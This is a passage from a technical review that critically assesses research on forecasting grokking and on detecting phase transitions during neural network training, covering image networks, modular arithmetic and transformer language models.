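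|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.7, 7.7, 8.7 | 85.5%, 79.6%, 74.0% | −0.84 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 0.8, 7.8, 7.8 | 56.6%, 49.1%, 46.2% | −0.87 | −0.26 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | 6.6, 8.2, 8.6 | 47.3%, 47.3%, 43.9% | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | 0.4, 7.2, 8.0 | 64.9%, 65.7%, 63.1% | −0.19 | −0.24 |

The correlations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are strong, but they aren't forecasts, because the count covers all 50 epochs. By the time it is complete, anyone can test the finished network. Jithendrakumar doesn't test a count that stops after ten epochs, which could only be 0, 1 or 2.

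The count also doesn't distinguish sudden jumps from steady drift. With a measurement every five epochs, a run can have at most about ten transitions, and the deeper networks came close to that. If S rose smoothly by 6% of its starting value every five epochs, every interval would count as a transition.

Differences in architecture alone could explain the correlation between the number of transitions and accuracy. ResNet-18 had far fewer transitions than the deeper networks and was also the most accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Once Jithendrakumar treated the three networks as separate categories, no significant correlation remained on any dataset. Network depth alone predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10 better than the number of transitions did (r = −0.93), and depth is known before training starts.

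On CIFAR-100, a correlation of −0.69 remained after Jithendrakumar controlled for depth as a numeric variable. This control assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the number of layers, but accuracy fell by 7.6 points from 18 to 50 layers and by only 2.9 points from 50 to 101. The average count follows a similar pattern, rising from 0.8 to 7.8 and then levelling off, so it may do little more than separate the ResNet-18 runs from the deeper ones.

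Every run used the same learning-rate schedule, a cosine decay from 0.01, which may have suited some networks better than others. Deeper ResNets are normally more accurate on ImageNet, but here ResNet-101's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11 points lower than ResNet-18's. If the steps were too large for the deeper networks, they could have both disturbed the networks' features and lowered their accuracy. Varying the schedule within one architecture would test this.

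The weaker results have different causes. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, all three networks had many transitions, so the count hardly distinguished them. For CIFAR-10-C, the networks were trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested on noisy, blurred or frosted ones. In that test, ResNet-50 had 18 times as many transitions as ResNet-18 and was slightly more accurate.

### Oscillations in the first 400 steps

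In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each run, they removed the slow trend from the first 400 steps of training loss and measured the energy of the remaining oscillations, which grows with the square of their size. Across the combinations, the pattern of this energy resembled that of test accuracy after 10,000 steps.

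In one of their runs on modular addition, the network memorised its training set within 300 steps and generalised at about 7,000, so a forecast at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps before generalisation.

The paper's main text sets no energy threshold for an alarm and gives no error rate on new runs. The learning rate and weight decay also affect both the oscillations and the outcome, so a forecast based on these settings alone might be just as accurate. Comparing runs with the same settings would show whether the oscillations improve the forecast. Notsawo and colleagues note that large learning rates increase oscillations without necessarily leading to grokking, and the symmetric split of the addition table produced loss spikes without grokking.

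Even the signal is not clearly defined. The abstract refers to the low-frequency components of the loss, but the main text treats them as the slow trend to remove.

### Weight norm and the length of the delay

The weight norm, the length of the vector of all the weights, leads to forecasts of when grokking will happen as well as whether it will. Let V be the square of this norm. If V shrinks by a small fixed fraction γ at each step after memorisation, the time it takes to fall from V_mem to a lower value V_post is

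(1/γ) log(V_mem / V_post).

With γ = 0.0014, a tenfold fall takes about 1,640 steps. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* that the grokking delay follows this formula, with V_post as the squared norm after grokking. In 49 runs of modular addition with seven different moduli, the formula's output and the actual delay had a correlation of 0.91. That calculation used V_post, which a forecaster doesn't have before grokking happens.

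For a real forecast, they fit an exponential curve to V over the 100 steps after memorisation and use the level where it flattens out as V_post. In 60 runs with identical settings, the average error was 34.6%, and the forecast was too long in 57 runs.

The formula predicts the delay less accurately than a simple average does. The delays listed for ten of these runs range from 800 to 1,400 steps. Predicting each delay as the average of the other nine gives an average error of 13%. The formula's error on the same ten runs is 31%, even when it is given the final norm.

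The forecasting method also doesn't quite match the theory behind it. An exponential curve approaches its final level but never reaches it. If V falls from 3,900 towards 300, the formula gives the time when V is still about 580, nearly twice the level it should have reached.

In later work, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, calibrated a similar law on one configuration and applied it to others:

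T_grok − T_mem ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ).

T_mem is the step at which training accuracy first reaches 99%, and T_grok is the step at which test accuracy first does. η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and V* is the squared norm at which test accuracy rises in the calibration runs. The constant κ corrects for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. The average error was 17.7% on 26 held-out runs and 23.3% on a wider set of 46 runs that included other architectures and tasks.

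This is much better evidence than the 60 identical runs, because the delays in the 26 runs differed by a factor of up to 41, so no constant guess could predict them all accurately. A harder baseline would rescale one known delay by 1/(ηλ), without measuring anything in the new run. How much the law outperforms that baseline would show how much the norm itself contributes to the prediction.

Weight decay on its own shrinks V by a fraction of about 2ηλ per step. The later paper finds that V shrinks at 0.24 times this rate in a one-layer transformer, whereas the earlier paper's fits imply about 0.7 times. Much of the difference may come from the fitting method, since the earlier fits allow V to level off and the later ones don't. A forecaster therefore can't take κ from one method and use it with the other.

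### Holding the norm in place

Correlation alone doesn't show whether the norm controls the delay, so Truong and colleagues intervened in six runs, either freezing the norm at memorisation or switching off weight decay. None of these runs grokked, while all three runs without an intervention did.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, give reason to doubt that a high norm prevents grokking. They trained a two-layer fully connected network on addition modulo 59 and noted the norm at which it naturally grokked. In further runs they rescaled the weights after every step, starting after memorisation, to hold the norm at ρ times that natural value. The network grokked at every level they tried, with a delay that followed

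T_grok ∝ e^(7.64ρ)

for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25. Holding the norm 10% higher therefore roughly doubled the time to grokking. The median rose from 1,492 steps at ρ = 0.85 to 27,925 at ρ = 1.30, where the formula already overestimates the delay.

At ρ = 1.30, no run grokked within 20,000 steps, so stopping there would have suggested that the high norm prevents grokking. Truong and colleagues had drawn that conclusion from an earlier experiment with a 20,000-step limit. The six failed runs with a frozen norm or no weight decay may also have needed more time.

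The effect depends on holding the norm fixed. When the weights were rescaled only once, the optimiser restored the norm as training continued, and the grokking time stayed within about 15% of normal. The effect was also weaker in a transformer with layer normalisation, which makes the network largely insensitive to the scale of earlier weights. Fixing the norm of any one group of weights there changed the delay by at most a factor of about two. Without layer normalisation, the exponential law returned, with an exponent about twice as large.

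These results make weight norm a necessary baseline for local complexity. Patel and Montufar's density can fall simply because the weights shrink, so a forecast based on it might add nothing to one based on the norm.

### Alarms and their lead times

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses a signal based on how much the order of training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, Xu takes one step on a small batch A and then one on a batch B, and compares the result with taking B first. On a loss surface with constant slope, the order makes no difference. The commutator defect is the size of the gap between the two results, divided by the sizes of the two steps. Xu registers a warning when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level.

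On SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came first in 11 of them. Xu fits the lead time as

0.149 × (t_grok)^1.18,

where t_grok is the step at which grokking occurs. For runs that grok after about 39,000 steps, this formula gives a lead longer than the whole run. The slowest run grokked at around 115,000 steps, and the formula gives it a lead of about 140,000, so the alarm would have come before training began. The curve summarises the data well on average (R² = 0.99), but it can't serve as a forecast for slow runs.

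*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports a harder test that includes runs that never grok. It covers 5 grokking runs and 12 others, none of which were used to set the alarm. The alarm's median lead over grokking was 574 steps, with an uncertainty interval from −226 to 2,426. The interval includes negative leads, so five runs aren't enough to show that the alarm usually comes before grokking.

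Advance warning is also overstated when it is counted from the first step at which a forecast happens to be right. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts the time of grokking for each of ten runs from the other nine, and reports a mean advance warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first step at which the error falls below 20%. Nobody watching the run would know that the forecast had become accurate, and a forecast that keeps changing can pass through the right answer by accident. The average error of 3.2% is for the last step before grokking, when it is too late for a warning to be useful.

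### A forecast based on a known mechanism

Howe forecasts when a small transformer will learn to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time, an ability called induction. Induction relies on an attention head that attends to the previous token, and this head forms first. In 30 runs that differed only in random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The alarm goes off when the head's score reaches 0.10, and Howe predicts that induction will emerge 975 steps later. After calibration on 15 runs, an interval about 300 steps wide contained this event in all 15 remaining runs. A constant guess would need an interval of 1,750 steps to cover every run. A threshold on the current loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

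Howe tested the rule on 15 runs that couldn't develop induction because he had removed either the repetition from the data or the network's second layer. The rule raised no false alarms in these runs. Howe then built an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful for another reason, and the rule raised false alarms in all ten runs that couldn't develop induction. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time as the head's score removed these false alarms.

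The gap of 975 steps between the alarm and the event wasn't constant either. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, which places the event at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This rule correctly covered all five runs at a learning rate that hadn't been used to derive it.

Forecasting worked less well in Howe's experiments on grokking. An alarm based on weight norm gave useful warning in ordinary runs on MNIST, but its median lead dropped to zero when an intervention altered the norm. On the modular arithmetic runs, no rule gave useful warning with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. These runs included networks that had learned much of the right structure without generalising.

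### When test accuracy falls again

A forecast also has to include how long the improvement should last. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images. Long after the network grokked, its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "anti-grokking" and found it both with and without weight decay.

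Several measures, including weight norm, activation sparsity, weight entropy and a measure of circuit complexity, tracked the earlier rise in accuracy but did not track the collapse. Only α detected it. α describes how quickly large eigenvalues become rare in a layer's weight correlations, and a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. Prakash and Martin regard values near 2 as ideal and report that α distinguishes the periods before grokking, during good generalisation and after the collapse.

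*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports the same pattern on modular addition, where average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. The embedding layer's α was 2.81 before grokking, 1.92 during it and 3.57 after the collapse. But according to the paper, α may be unreliable after the collapse, because many layers no longer have the kind of spectrum it describes. Telling these three periods apart afterwards is also easier than predicting the collapse before it begins.

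The collapse matters for local complexity because Humayun and colleagues' main MNIST run used a similar network and the same number of images. If the count stayed low while accuracy collapsed, a low count would not indicate that a network will keep generalising.

### A forecast from local complexity

None of the forecasts above uses local complexity. Testing one that does would require first fixing the radius, the number of directions, the inputs and the layers included in the count. The forecast could be issued when the count has stayed at least 10% below its highest value for two measurements in a row. The event being forecast needs an equally exact definition, such as the first step at which accuracy under AutoAttack passes 30% at a stated ε.

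A first group of runs would set the 10% threshold and the usual gap between alarm and event. A second group, with new seeds and some new settings, would test them. The test needs more than ordinary runs with true labels, since most of those may eventually become robust. For forecasts of test accuracy, it should include the symmetric split of the addition table and networks trained on random labels, which go through a second descent without generalising. For forecasts of robustness, it should include networks with batch normalisation, trained long enough to show that their robustness isn't just delayed.

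The rule would then have to beat both the simple baselines on the same runs and a direct check of accuracy under attack on a few hundred held-out images. In the image runs, robustness began to rise soon after the count fell, so the direct check might give nearly as much warning.

The measurements are fast enough to be practical. Each takes about 28 seconds for ResNet18, so measuring every 1,000 steps would add roughly an hour and a half to a run of 200,000 steps. Most of the computing time would go to training enough networks that never improve.

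## Transformer language models: deciding whether a training curve contains a transition

Anyone who forecasts a transition assumes that training contains one. A steep section of the training curve is weak evidence of a transition, because the choice of metric, axis or average can make a gradual change look abrupt, or an abrupt one gradual. Transformer language models are useful for checking proposed transitions because researchers can compare a boundary in one measurement with changes in vocabulary, grammar and attention in the same run.

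### Effects of the metric, the axis and the average

Suppose a model must produce ten tokens (words or pieces of words) in a row and gets each one right independently with the same probability.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Accuracy per token grows less in the second interval than in the first, but most of the gain in accuracy on complete answers comes in the second. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise an argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that many sudden "emergent abilities" of large language models come from metrics like accuracy on complete answers.

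A logarithmic step axis can have a similar effect. For example, an error that decays exponentially, losing 0.01% of its remaining value at every step, reaches 90% of its starting value at about step 1,050 and 10% at about step 23,000. Those two steps are 1.34 powers of ten apart, which is about a quarter of a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000. The error therefore seems to stay level for 1,000 steps and then drop, although a linear axis shows it falling fastest at the start, with no transition.

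Averaging training curves across runs can hide real jumps. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% accuracy, one at step 1,000, the next at step 2,000 and so on up to 10,000, their average climbs by ten points every 1,000 steps and looks like steady learning. Lining the runs up at their jumps would recover the sharp change, but it can also produce a false one. If the runs are flat apart from noise and a researcher lines each one up at its largest rise, the average will show a step caused only by noise.

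Exact-match scoring, a logarithmic step axis and averaging over runs affect how sharp the local complexity curve looks more than they affect its shape. Exact match always rises when accuracy per token rises, and a logarithmic axis keeps the training steps in order, so neither can turn a steady fall into a fall, a rise and another fall. But both can change how abrupt a turn looks, and averaging runs that peak at different times makes the peak lower and broader.

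### The local learning coefficient

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divided training into stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how much room there is to change a network's weights without raising the loss much. "Local" here refers to a neighbourhood in the space of weights, whereas local complexity concerns a neighbourhood of an input.

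Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ is the LLC. With a single parameter w and a minimum at w = 0, the calculation is short:

| Loss | Values of w with loss up to ε | Shrinkage when ε falls 10,000-fold | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | from −√ε to √ε | 100-fold | 1/2 |
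| 100w² | a range one tenth as wide | 100-fold | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 10-fold | 1/4 |
| 0 (w has no effect) | the whole neighbourhood | none | 0 |

The losses w² and 100w² have the same LLC, so the LLC doesn't measure how sharply the loss curves. When each parameter contributes a separate term, the terms' LLCs add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A network that depends on more of its parameters has a higher LLC, which is why Hoogland and colleagues also treat the LLC as a measure of complexity.

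Nobody can calculate a transformer's LLC exactly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it. They start from saved weights, move them at random while pulling them back towards the starting point, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise means that low-loss weights are easy to find nearby, so the LLC is low. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a network in mid-training isn't at one, but the estimates were stable throughout training when the pull towards the starting point was strong enough.

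### Boundaries at plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues put a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levels off. The idea comes from Bayesian inference, in which a region of weights with loss ℓ and LLC λ has a free energy of about nℓ + λ log n after n data points, and the region with the lowest free energy dominates. If one region has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20, the second becomes dominant at about n = 9,100. The LLC would then jump from one plateau to a higher one.

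This is an analogy, because gradient training isn't Bayesian inference and n counts data points rather than training steps. It explains rises in the LLC better than falls. Hoogland and colleagues observed both, and they regard a full theory of the falls as an open problem.

To find the plateaus, they smoothed the curve lightly and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the step number. They placed a boundary wherever the size of this slope reached a local minimum below a small threshold. If the LLC drifts by 0.001 per step, its slope on the logarithmic axis is 1 at step 1,000 and 100 at step 100,000, so the same drift could count as a plateau early in training but not late. Only boundaries where the curve becomes exactly flat, such as peaks and troughs, do not depend on the choice of axis.

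Their language model had about three million parameters and two attention layers, with no other layers between them. The researchers found five stages in training, then looked for changes in the model's behavior and in how its attention heads worked.

| Steps | Main change found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and uses word position |
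| 6,500 to 8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token develop, and the LLC falls |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads form, and the model learns from earlier text in its input |
| after 17,000 | none |

The boundary at step 900 has the best independent support. Around that step, the model's predictions most closely matched the frequencies of token pairs in the data, then diverged from them. The boundary at step 6,500 is less clear because the heads that later carried out induction had begun to work together before it, and the first-layer heads' attention to the previous token kept increasing past the next boundary.

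Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions with other random seeds, so the plateaus aren't specific to one run. But they searched for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, and a long enough list of measurements will contain a match for almost any boundary. A fairer test would choose the measurements first and check whether they match the plateaus better than they match randomly placed boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues performed no intervention and leave the causal link to future work. One possible intervention is to use transformers that can't develop induction, like Howe's. If the plateaus at steps 8,500 and 17,000 remained in such runs, induction could not be their cause.

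A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Its LLC fell substantially between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Over the same period, it kept improving on typical examples but got worse on examples with unusually large inputs. Many weights in its last normalisation layer also shrank to zero, which would make the output insensitive to other parameters and so help to explain the fall in LLC. Falling complexity accompanied a loss of robustness in this model, the opposite of what Humayun and colleagues found for local complexity. The two measures therefore aren't interchangeable, and a fall in complexity isn't enough to predict how a network will handle unusual inputs.

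### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, went further by changing the proposed cause during training. They trained BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words, and tracked how well its attention heads picked out the word that each word depends on grammatically. They also tracked its score on BLiMP, a test that uses pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, so guessing scores 50%.

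The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The grammatical attention pattern appeared suddenly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise steeply later in the drop. Chen and colleagues call these two moments the structure onset and the capabilities onset.

They took precautions against all three misleading effects. They plotted three seeds separately, and in each the attention pattern emerged almost entirely within a short period, at a consistent time. The transitions remained when they used continuous metrics instead of accuracy, and when they replaced the step number with the size of the weights.

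Each precaution has limits. Separate curves show whether the jump is sharp in each run, but three seeds give little information about how much its timing varies. A continuous metric can hide a real jump if it averages over many abilities, as the loss on ordinary text does. Changing the horizontal axis can't by itself establish whether the curve contains a transition, because training has no natural unit of time and any steadily rising curve becomes a straight line when plotted against itself.

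The intervention added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Grammatical attention | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

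Penalising the attention pattern removed the steep rise in BLiMP. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because rewarding the pattern hurt the loss and GLUE (the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks after further training) even more than penalising it did, but left BLiMP unchanged.

The attention pattern seems necessary for the later jump but not for grammar as a whole. Chen and colleagues conclude that handling complex grammar requires it, but the penalised networks still scored 0.67, which is about 70% of the normal advantage over guessing. Ordinary runs with a stronger pattern also weren't better at language.

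They also lifted the penalty at different times. Lifting it early let the attention pattern appear, sometimes sooner and more strongly than usual, but after long suppression the pattern's sudden rise never occurred. Results were worst when they lifted the penalty around step 6,000, while the penalised network was improving rapidly by another method. The same change to training therefore had different effects at different times, which is better evidence for distinct stages than the shape of any curve. But the improvement around step 6,000 occurred in the penalised runs, so this experiment doesn't directly date a boundary in ordinary training.

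Chen and colleagues measured BERT's complexity by estimating the number of independent directions in which its internal representations vary. This number also fell, rose between the structure onset and the capabilities onset, and then fell for the rest of training. As in several of the image networks, the second fall began at about the same time as the improvement in behaviour and gave little warning of it.

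### Hidden states that a smooth curve can produce

A hidden Markov model can divide training into stages automatically. It assumes that each saved copy of a network belongs to one of a few unseen states, that each state has its own typical measurements, and that training moves between states with fixed probabilities. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) fitted such models to 14 statistics of the weights, including their size and spread, from 40 runs of each task. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

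The method always describes training as a series of states, even if training has none. Suppose a statistic rises along a straight line from 0 to 3 over 300 checkpoints. A single state covers the whole range, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Three states each cover a third of it, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Using three states improves the log-likelihood by about 320, while the BIC penalty for the extra parameters is only about 35. Three states therefore have a better BIC than one, although the statistic rises at a constant rate and has no transition.

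Something similar may have happened with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues describe its training as smooth, yet the fitted model still divided it into several states, and the size of the weights grew across every boundary between them. All 40 runs passed through the states in the same order, which shows that the runs were alike but not that each run had stages.

The states are more informative where runs differ. On addition modulo 113, runs that went directly from the first state to the final one generalised sooner than runs that passed through one or two more. But the boundaries between states didn't match the best-established division of training. The first state included both the untrained network and the completion of memorisation, while Nanda's analysis of the same task treats memorisation as a separate stage. The weight statistics evidently changed too little at that point to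 produce a boundary.

Hu and colleagues also changed the training procedure. Removing batch normalisation and residual connections from ResNet18 made its runs take different paths, and stabilising the grokking networks, for example by adding normalisation layers, greatly shortened the delay before generalisation. These experiments show that the variety of paths depends on the network and optimiser, but they don't confirm any particular boundary. Confirming one would require changing what happens at that boundary and checking whether the later states still appear.

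### Word statistics in a small Shakespeare model

Hong and Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They ran five seeds for 600 steps, which they also call epochs, and measured the text it produced. The average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters and several other measures changed direction, but the loss curve was smooth. They place the transition at steps 230 to 250, but elsewhere they say step 350 corresponds "precisely" to the same sharp turns.

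Hong and Hong's main evidence is that several measures changed together, though two of these are less independent than they seem. They divided the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. They then computed the dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean, which is 1 if the count follows a Poisson distribution. They interpret a value below 1 as a sign of hidden order.

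The fixed window size produces low dispersion even without order. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct words in a 21-word window has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p). The dispersion is therefore 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones.

| Share of words that are correct | Dispersion, correct words | Dispersion, incorrect words |
|---|---|---|
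| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

This is the "dispersion flip" that Hong and Hong report, and it follows from a gradual rise in the share of correct words. The same gradual rise would also increase their other statistical measure, the distance between the observed counts and a Poisson distribution, for correct words and decrease it for incorrect ones. The calculation doesn't explain the brief reversals they saw near the proposed transition, but it makes the overall change much weaker evidence for a transition. Agreement between several metrics strengthens the case only if the metrics could have disagreed.

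The way the model generated text could also have made the change look sharper. By default, Hong and Hong had the model choose the most likely character every time. If only "o" and one other character can follow "y", raising the probability of "o" from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the model from never writing "o" there to always writing it. Counting words in such text therefore reintroduces the threshold effect that they set out to avoid. Measuring the probability of "you" in a fixed set of sentences throughout training would avoid this problem. They performed no intervention, so neither their measurements nor any experiment has yet distinguished a transition from steady improvement in spelling.

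### GPT-2 at step 17,800

*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports a transition in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Xu takes a window of ten weight updates and lists their singular values (their strengths in each independent direction) from largest to smallest. The signal k* is the position of the largest relative drop between neighbouring values. It was typically 3 up to step 17,800 and 2 afterwards. Xu calls each such shift a phase transition, but this one may have a simpler cause.

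The shift coincides with a change of dataset. Xu labels the steps up to 17,800 "FineWeb pretrain" and the later ones "Post-shift (OWT)". OWT usually stands for OpenWebText, another collection of web text. The set-up also lists a learning rate for fine-tuning, so the size of the training steps may have changed at the same time. Different text produces different updates, so the change in k* is a response to the researcher's action and doesn't show that training on one dataset produces a transition by itself.

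The measure can also jump when the updates barely change. If the first four singular values are 100, 90, 80 and 70, and no later relative drop is larger than these, the largest comes after the third value, so k* is 3. Lowering the third value from 80 to 79 changes k* to 2.

Two extra runs from the same checkpoint would separate the explanations. One would continue on FineWeb past step 17,800, and the other would switch datasets several thousand steps later. If k* changes only after the switch, the new data caused the shift. Xu's results on grokking come from separate experiments, so the dataset change doesn't affect them.

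### Testing a break against a smooth curve

The rules these studies use to find boundaries can find them even in smooth curves. Chen and colleagues date a break at the step where the slope over the next Δ steps exceeds the slope over the previous Δ steps by the most. Every curve has such a step. For a smooth S-shaped (logistic) rise and a small Δ, it comes when the curve has completed 21% of its rise. The rule is useful for comparing the timing of two changes, but it can't show that either was abrupt.

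A change-point test adds the missing comparison:

1. Fit a plausible smooth curve to the run, such as an exponential decay or an S-shaped rise.
2. Fit a curve that may change its slope or level at one unknown step, and record how much this reduces the error.
3. Generate many artificial runs from the smooth curve, with noise as large and as persistent as in the real run, and repeat both fits on each.
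4. Accept the break only if it improves the fit to the real run more than it does in, say, 95% of the artificial ones.

The artificial runs are needed because the test searches for the best break among many candidates. With a 5% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be more than 99%. Neighbouring points on a training curve aren't independent, so the actual chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

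What the test can establish depends largely on the choice of smooth curve. The test will reject a straight line for almost any training curve. If it rejects a single exponential, the training curve may still be the sum of two exponentials with different speeds, as in the label noise example, which needed no change in the rules of training. Widely spaced checkpoints also limit the test. If a network is saved every 1,000 steps, a smooth rise over 50 steps and an instantaneous jump will look identical.

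### Sharpness and network size

Showing a strict phase transition requires evidence from networks of different sizes. Let T be the step at which an ability reaches half its final level, and w the number of steps it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of that level. If w/T shrinks towards zero as the network grows, the change approaches a discontinuity on the scale of the whole run. If w/T settles at a positive value such as 0.3, the rise is just as gradual in larger networks, relative to T. This comparison is called finite-size scaling. The proof for sparse parity by Barak and colleagues describes a limit of this type.

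Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, derive a strict transition in a model simple enough to solve. A linear student network starts with random weights and learns to imitate a fixed linear teacher network whose weight matrix has only one independent direction. With step size ε, the random part of the student's weights shrinks to a fraction q = (1 − ε)^t after t steps, while the part learned from the teacher grows to 1 − q.

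The eigenvalues of the student's weight covariance matrix initially form a continuous band. In the limit of large matrices, one eigenvalue separates from the band when

(1 − q)/q > σ · r^(1/4),

where σ sets the size of the starting weights and r is the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs. For σ = 1, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, this happens once q drops below 1/2, at step 7. Before the threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the band. Afterwards it moves away, so its position relative to the edge has a true kink in the limit.

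Every step multiplies the loss by (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, both before and after step 7, so the loss has no kink. A strict transition in one measured quantity can therefore occur while training follows the same rule throughout and performance shows no visible change. This means even a proven phase transition need not divide training into stages with different dynamics.

Some strict transitions occur as a hyperparameter changes, rather than during training. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained networks on MNIST to convergence, then repeatedly increased a penalty β on the squared size of the weights and retrained them to convergence. The error jumped at several values of β, and at each of the five largest jumps the networks lost the ability to recognise particular digits.

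A simple calculation shows why such jumps can occur in a network of fixed size. Suppose one solution has an error of 0.1 and a squared weight size of 10, and another has an error of 1 and a squared weight size of 1. If the penalty has strength β, their total losses are 0.1 + 10β and 1 + β, so the better solution switches abruptly at β = 0.1. Each point in these experiments is a converged network plotted against β, so the jumps are not evidence that a single run with constant β passes through a transition.

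### The claimed dimensional transition in grokking

*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (Wang, April 2026) uses finite-size scaling to argue that grokking is a phase transition. The networks learned XOR for a single pair of binary digits and ranged over eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, with six seeds per size.

At each training step, Wang treated the parameters as points in a random network. Points with unusually large gradients passed part of their value to their neighbours, which could then pass it on, setting off an avalanche. The size of the largest avalanche grew roughly as N^D, where N is the number of parameters. Wang reports that D was 0.90 before the networks learned the task and 1.20 afterwards. From the smallest network to the largest, the largest avalanche would therefore grow about 18-fold before learning and 47-fold after.

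A change in this exponent is different from a transition that sharpens with size. D is a slope across all eight network sizes, so no single network has a value of D that could jump. Wang describes the rise in D as continuous and reports that networks of different sizes learned the task at different times, between epochs 12 and 134. During that period, D calculated at a given epoch combines networks that have learned the task with others that haven't. Splitting each run at the point when its network learned the task avoids this mixing, but gives only an average before and an average after, which would also differ if the avalanches grew gradually.

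The meaning of D = 1, which Wang treats as the critical value, is also uncertain. Wang got it from the average total avalanche in tests with random gradients, whereas the values of 0.90 and 1.20 come from the largest avalanche. In the real runs, the exponent was 1.00 for the largest avalanche and 1.15 for the average, so the choice of statistic can shift it by about as much as the reported distance from 1. A value near 1 is also unsurprising for random gradients, because Wang always sets the threshold so that the top 10% of gradients exceed it, which makes the number of points that start an avalanche proportional to N.

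XOR also makes the behavioural change hard to interpret. It has only four inputs, and Wang used all four for both training and evaluation. Accuracy can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so any change in accuracy is a jump, and there are no unseen examples to test for late generalisation. Wang acknowledges that this isn't grokking in the usual sense and cites a companion study that found the same change in D on addition modulo 59.

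A direct test would train networks of many widths on modular addition, with the same data and enough checkpoints to measure w in every run. Wang recorded gradients only every ten epochs, so the fastest XOR networks had at most two recordings before they learned the task. The learning rate also needs care, because a rate that suits a narrow network may make a wide one unstable and change w for reasons unrelated to size. Humayun and colleagues' MNIST networks, which were 20 to 2,000 neurons wide, would allow the same test for the second descent. The test would take the number of steps the count needs to fall halfway from its peak to its final level, and divide it by the step at which the count peaks. If the descent is a strict transition, this ratio should shrink towards zero as the networks get wider.
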